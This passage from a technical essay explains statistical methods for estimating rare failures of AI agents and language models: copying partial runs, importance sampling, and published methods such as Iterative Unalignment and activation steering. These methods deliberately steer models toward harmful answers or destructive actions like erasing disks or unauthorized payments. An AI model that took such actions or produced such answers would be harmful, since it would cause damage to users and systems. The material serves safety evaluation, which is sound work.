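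They propose a program that checks each copy or restoration against a record the agent can't alter, and blocks any that would break the rules. This protects the school, but an analyst who wants to estimate risk still needs a hundred copies of the agent to continue independently, including those that would make a forbidden payment. The practical solution is to replace the bank and the suppliers with simulated ones that the software can copy. The estimate then applies to the agent in the simulation, and may be wrong if the real services respond differently.

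Each copy also needs its own random seed. If every copy continued with the same seed and received the same responses, they would all do the same thing and add no information. When agents share files or messages, the software has to copy the whole group and everything they share.

### Failures without warning

Some agent failures have natural stages. An agent that breaks into a computer system may first find a password, then try it, and then move to another machine. Each stage could serve as a level.

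Other failures happen without warning. Suppose a single action, erasing a disk, counts as a failure, and the toy agent has a 0.005% chance of taking it at each step. Over 20 steps the failure probability is again about 0.0010. At any given step, all the runs that have not failed are equally likely to fail later. No progress score can identify runs that are more likely to fail, so copying at the end of a step has no advantage over plain sampling.

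The analyst may still be able to split within the action, because the model writes it one token at a time. For example, the agent might begin a deletion command at 1% of its steps, choose to delete everything in a location 10% of those times, and name the wrong location in 5% of those cases:

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00005

The probability is still 0.005% per step, but it is now divided into three levels. The software could copy the half-written command at each level. It would not need to copy the environment until the copies began to act, because an unfinished command has not changed anything. The analyst would need to be able to pause the model partway through an action and to know which words to look for.

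## Can runs be steered toward failure and the estimate corrected?

Copying partial runs cannot help when the toy agent fails by erasing a disk in a single action, because the erasure happens without warning. If the analyst can alter the agent, however, they can use importance sampling, which means making the erasure more common and then correcting the estimate for the change. Some nuclear analysts use this method to steer simulated accidents. If the analyst raises the chance of an erasure from 0.005% to 5% at each step, about 64% of runs fail, and about 165 runs give a relative error of 10%, compared with 100,000 runs for plain sampling.

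### How the correction works

Write P(run) for the probability of a run under the original agent and Q(run) for its probability under the altered agent, the proposal. The failure probability is the sum of P(run) over all failing runs. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(run) leaves the sum unchanged:

P(failure) = sum over failing runs of Q(run) × [P(run) / Q(run)]

The right-hand side is an average over runs of the altered agent. A failing run counts as P(run) / Q(run), which is its weight, and a harmless run counts as zero. The analyst therefore draws N runs from the altered agent and calculates

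estimate = sum of the weights of the failing runs / N

This estimate is unbiased as long as the altered agent has some chance of producing every failing run that the original agent could produce.

Both versions of the agent work in the same environment, so the probabilities of the environment's responses cancel, and the weight depends only on the actions:

weight = [P(action 1) / Q(action 1)] × [P(action 2) / Q(action 2)] × … × [P(last action) / Q(last action)]

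The analyst needs token probabilities from both versions of the agent, but not the probabilities of the responses. The software also doesn't have to save and restore the environment, because every run starts from the beginning. However, the altered agent does harmful things more often, so it should run only in a closed environment.

Yang and colleagues show that the variance has two sources:

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

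r is the share of the altered agent's runs that fail. D is the variance of the failing runs' weights divided by the square of their mean, which measures how uneven those weights are. The first term is large when failures are scarce, and the second is large when a few failing runs have much larger weights than the rest. In plain sampling every weight is 1, so D is zero and only the scarcity of failures matters.

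A perfect proposal would produce only failing runs and multiply the probability of each by the same factor. A single run would then give the exact failure probability. But that factor is 1 divided by the failure probability, so the analyst would already have to know it.

### The toy agent with more deletions

Return to the toy agent that fails after three file deletions. Suppose the analyst raises the probability of a deletion from 0.01 to 0.15 and scales down the other actions to match. Each deletion then contributes a factor of 0.01/0.15, or 0.067, to the weight, and each other action contributes 0.99/0.85, or 1.16. A run with exactly three deletions has a weight of

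0.067³ × 1.16¹⁷ ≈ 0.0040

Such runs make up 24% of the total and account for nearly all of the estimate. In the variance formula, scarcity contributes 0.68 and unevenness 2.1, so the relative error is √(2.8/N), or 10% with about 280 runs.

This example flatters the method, because the analyst knew that deletion was the action to raise and roughly how far to raise it. Other choices do much worse:

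| Altered agent | Share of runs that fail | Runs needed for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No change (plain sampling) | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| Deletion raised to 15% | 60% | 280 |
| Deletion raised to 50% | 99.98% | 84,000 |
| All nine unusual actions raised to 2% each | 0.7% | 33,000 |
| All nine unusual actions raised to 5% each | 7.5% | 1.1 million |

When the probability of deletion is raised to 50%, nearly every run fails, but a typical run has about ten deletions, which the original agent would almost never make. Runs with exactly three deletions, which account for most of the true failure probability, come up only about once in 920 runs. An analyst who doesn't know which unusual action is dangerous can raise the probabilities of all nine, but raising them to 2% each saves little, and raising them to 5% each takes 11 times as many runs as plain sampling.

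### Why long runs are difficult

A run's weight is the product of one factor per step, so small differences between the two agents accumulate. The average weight over all runs is always 1, but the average squared weight grows with the length of the run. For a single step, the average squared weight is the sum of P(action)²/Q(action) over all possible actions. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight for the whole run is the product of these sums.

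Raising the toy agent's deletion probability from 1% to 6.5% makes the value about 1.05 per step. Over longer runs it becomes:

| Steps | Mean squared weight |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 |
| 53 | 13 |
| 213 | 33,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10^21 |

When the weights have a mean of 1 and an enormous mean square, almost every run has a negligible weight and a tiny share have huge ones. A sample of practical size will usually contain none of the runs with huge weights, so the estimate will usually be far too low.

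The growth comes only from steps that the analyst alters. If the two agents have the same action probabilities at a step, that step's factor is exactly 1. Altering 20 steps out of 1,000 would keep the mean squared weight at 2.7, but the analyst would have to know which 20 matter.

A language model makes this harder because any change to it tends to affect many tokens, including ones that have no bearing on failure. Suppose each token multiplies the mean squared weight by only 1.001. With one 100-token action per step, it would grow by a factor of about 200 after 53 steps and about 1.8 billion after 213.

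### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the altered model to fail more often while limiting how far it departs from the original. It changes the model's parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training, through a small set of added ones. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The altered model writes a batch of 128 texts.
2. The program scores each text with a surrogate, a signal that should rise as the failure becomes more likely. If the "failure" is the appearance of a particular word, the surrogate is the average log-probability the altered model gives that word at each position. This provides guidance even when the word never appears.
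3. The program subtracts a penalty for differences between the two models' next-token probabilities, which it compares over the whole vocabulary at every position.
4. It adjusts the parameters to increase the result.
5. It strengthens the penalty if the importance weights have become too uneven and relaxes it if they are fairly even.

After 300 rounds, the program freezes the altered model, draws new texts and calculates the weighted estimate.

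Training doesn't require examples of the failure, which helps when nobody has seen one. But the analyst needs access to the model's parameters and a surrogate that leads toward the failure.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). GPT-2 Small continued "Once upon a time" for 10, 30 or 50 tokens, and Gemma-2 wrote the first 10 tokens of a story. Most of the events were appearances of a particular token, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. The researchers could check such small probabilities because the models compute the chance of every possible token at each position. They averaged those chances over about a million ordinary texts to get reference values with relative errors of around 1% for the rarest tokens.

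For tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, they calculated how many samples would put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the reference:

| Model and output length | Iterative Unalignment | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million |
| GPT-2 Small, 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million |
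| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,445 | 135 million |

These counts leave out training, but even with it included, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7. Individual estimates were rough, though. With 128 samples after training, 95% of GPT-2 Small's estimates for these tokens fell within a factor of about 15 of the reference, so a true probability of one in 100 million could come out as one in 7 million or one in 1.5 billion.

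Events that required three words were harder. The method needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than plain sampling when the words had to appear in a fixed order, but at most 196 times fewer when any order counted, because the altered model had to cover all six orders. An agent may similarly reach a failure by many routes.

Training also makes the method a poor choice for more common failures. One three-word event had a probability of about one in 2,000, similar to the toy agent's failure probability. Iterative Unalignment needed 15 times fewer samples to estimate that probability, but about 11 times as much computing in total.

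### Other ways to steer a language model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter the model's activations instead of its parameters. They average the activations over a set of safe examples and over a set of unsafe ones, then add a multiple of the difference between the two averages while the model writes. To limit the change, their method can blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and it can return to the original model after a set number of tokens, from which point every factor in the weight is 1.

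They tested this on 313 harmful requests and five models trained to refuse them. Repeated sampling was clearly necessary, because Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the likeliest token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random attempts. The steered models needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to give similar estimates, for probabilities down to about one in 10,000.

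Yang and colleagues object that activation steering needs examples of the target behavior to find the direction of change, and actual failures to tune its strength. They also point out that plain sampling could not verify its estimates below one in 10,000. The need for examples is a smaller problem for harmful answers, which are easy to collect from other models or requests, than for a failure that has never occurred.

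An earlier method combines importance sampling with copying partial texts. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a "twist function" that estimates how likely a partial text is to end in the target event. The method uses this function to choose which partial texts to copy, and can also use it to raise the probability of promising tokens. A poor twist function increases the variance of the final estimate but does not bias it.

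They applied this to generating toxic stories with a very small model, where finding one could take hundreds of thousands of plain samples. The method needed orders of magnitude fewer samples when the twist function also altered the token probabilities than when it only guided the copying. Copying then made no difference, because the altered probabilities already led to the target.

Learning a twist function also requires examples of the event. Zhao and colleagues generated approximate examples with the partly trained function, but Yang and colleagues argue that finding any examples becomes a rare-event problem in itself. Yang and colleagues tested a version that used a hand-built score instead of a learned twist function on ten events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−6. It did slightly worse than plain sampling because its copies came from only a few partial texts. Since the test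 did not involve a learned function, the result is only weak evidence about Zhao and colleagues' full method.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and build a chain of texts. At each link, the program cuts the current text at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. It always accepts a new text with a higher score. If the score is lower, it accepts the new text with probability

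e^(−bias × drop in score)

and otherwise keeps the old one. A larger bias pushes the chain further toward high scores. The program runs chains with several biases and reweights the texts to recover the original probabilities. It needs only the completed texts, so an outside evaluator could use it on a model whose developer does not release the parameters or token probabilities.

Their main test measured how often a small story-writing model produced text that was hard to read. The chains generated about as many tokens as plain sampling but reached scores that were orders of magnitude rarer. The most extreme stories were mostly repeated syllables. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the estimates for the rarest scores by nearly 100%, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude.

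The chain can also fail to find the event. Yang and colleagues ran it on five of their single-token events, with 1.38 times the computing that Iterative Unalignment used. It estimated the two most common events well or moderately well but never produced the other three, whose probabilities ranged from about 2 in a million down to 1 in 70 million. The chains still passed a standard convergence check. The comparison somewhat favors Iterative Unalignment, because it trained a separate model for each token while the chains used the same biases for all five. Dorman and colleagues had also used about 60 times as many texts in their own test. But they acknowledge that a yes-or-no event needs a smoother score to guide the chain, which is the same difficulty as finding a good surrogate.

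### Missing a route to failure

The most serious error in importance sampling can be impossible to detect from the results. Suppose the toy agent also fails if it makes three unauthorized payments, and a payment is another of the unusual actions with a probability of 0.01. The true failure probability is now about 0.0020. An analyst who knows only about deletions raises the probability of a deletion to 0.15 and draws 280 runs, as before.

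In about nine out of ten such analyses, no run fails through payments alone. The analyst gets an estimate near 0.0010 with an apparent relative error of about 10%, and concludes that the true value is probably between 0.0008 and 0.0012. In the remaining analyses, a run that fails through payments may have a weight of up to 21, which would add 0.075 to the estimate, nearly 40 times the true probability. The method is unbiased only on average over many analyses, because these rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

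Drawing more runs from the same altered agent improves the estimate only slowly, and uneven weights, the usual warning sign of a poor proposal, are absent. The analyst sees only the weights of the failures that occurred, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these cannot show whether the altered model has missed other routes to failure. Their penalty can keep the model from concentrating on a few failures, but it cannot recover a route that the surrogate neglects.

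A very low estimate is therefore ambiguous. For one request, Angell and colleagues' method put the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at 5 in a trillion. The chance might be that low, or the steered model might have produced only harmful answers that the original model would almost never write and missed those it would be more likely to write. An estimate of exactly zero is easier to notice. Parulekar and Liu report that importance sampling over prompts often returns zero for the rarest events because it finds no prompt that triggers them.

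One defense is to steer runs toward a step that every route to failure must include. If an agent can destroy data only by issuing a delete command, the analyst can raise the probability of delete commands in general and leave open how the agent gets permission to use them. Yang and colleagues recommend such broad surrogates because false alarms only waste samples, while a missed route can ruin the estimate. In a preliminary test, the errors in their estimates grew as the surrogate's target became less like the actual event.

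Another option is to draw a share of the runs from the original agent. If each run has a 10% chance of using it from start to finish, and the weights account for this, no weight can exceed 10. But the original agent still has to find the missed route by chance. By the 3/n rule, if 3,000 ordinary runs produce no unfamiliar failure, the upper limit on the combined probability of all missed routes is about one in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million ordinary runs, as many as plain sampling needs without steering.

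Methods that do not use importance sampling can also lack an independent check. Eshra and colleagues, who search for extreme responses in levels, claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they could compare with plain sampling.

### From short texts to agents

None of these four methods was tested on an agent that uses tools. Yang and colleagues tested texts of at most 50 tokens, and Dorman and colleagues tested texts of at most 100. An agent may write that much in a single action and then take dozens or hundreds more actions. Yang and colleagues found no steady loss of efficiency between 10 and 50 tokens, which is encouraging, but a 53-step run with 100 tokens per step is about a hundred times longer than their longest text.

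Angell and colleagues wrote out a version for conversations in which a program simulates the user. The probabilities of the user's responses cancel from the weight, as those of an agent's environment do. They did not test this version, and they excluded models that reason in writing before they answer. Written reasoning adds its own factors to the weight, even if only the final answer can count as a failure.

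The tests also used fixed prompts, and small changes to a prompt can have large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28%. An agent in effect receives a new prompt at every step, because each search result or error message changes what it reads. Therefore, an altered agent that fails often after one search result may rarely fail after another, and its training would have to cover both.

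That training could be expensive. Iterative Unalignment used 38,400 texts to train each altered model. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on the simulated company network had a median cost of $168 per run. At that price, 38,400 agent runs would cost about $6.5 million, not including the runs needed for the estimate itself.
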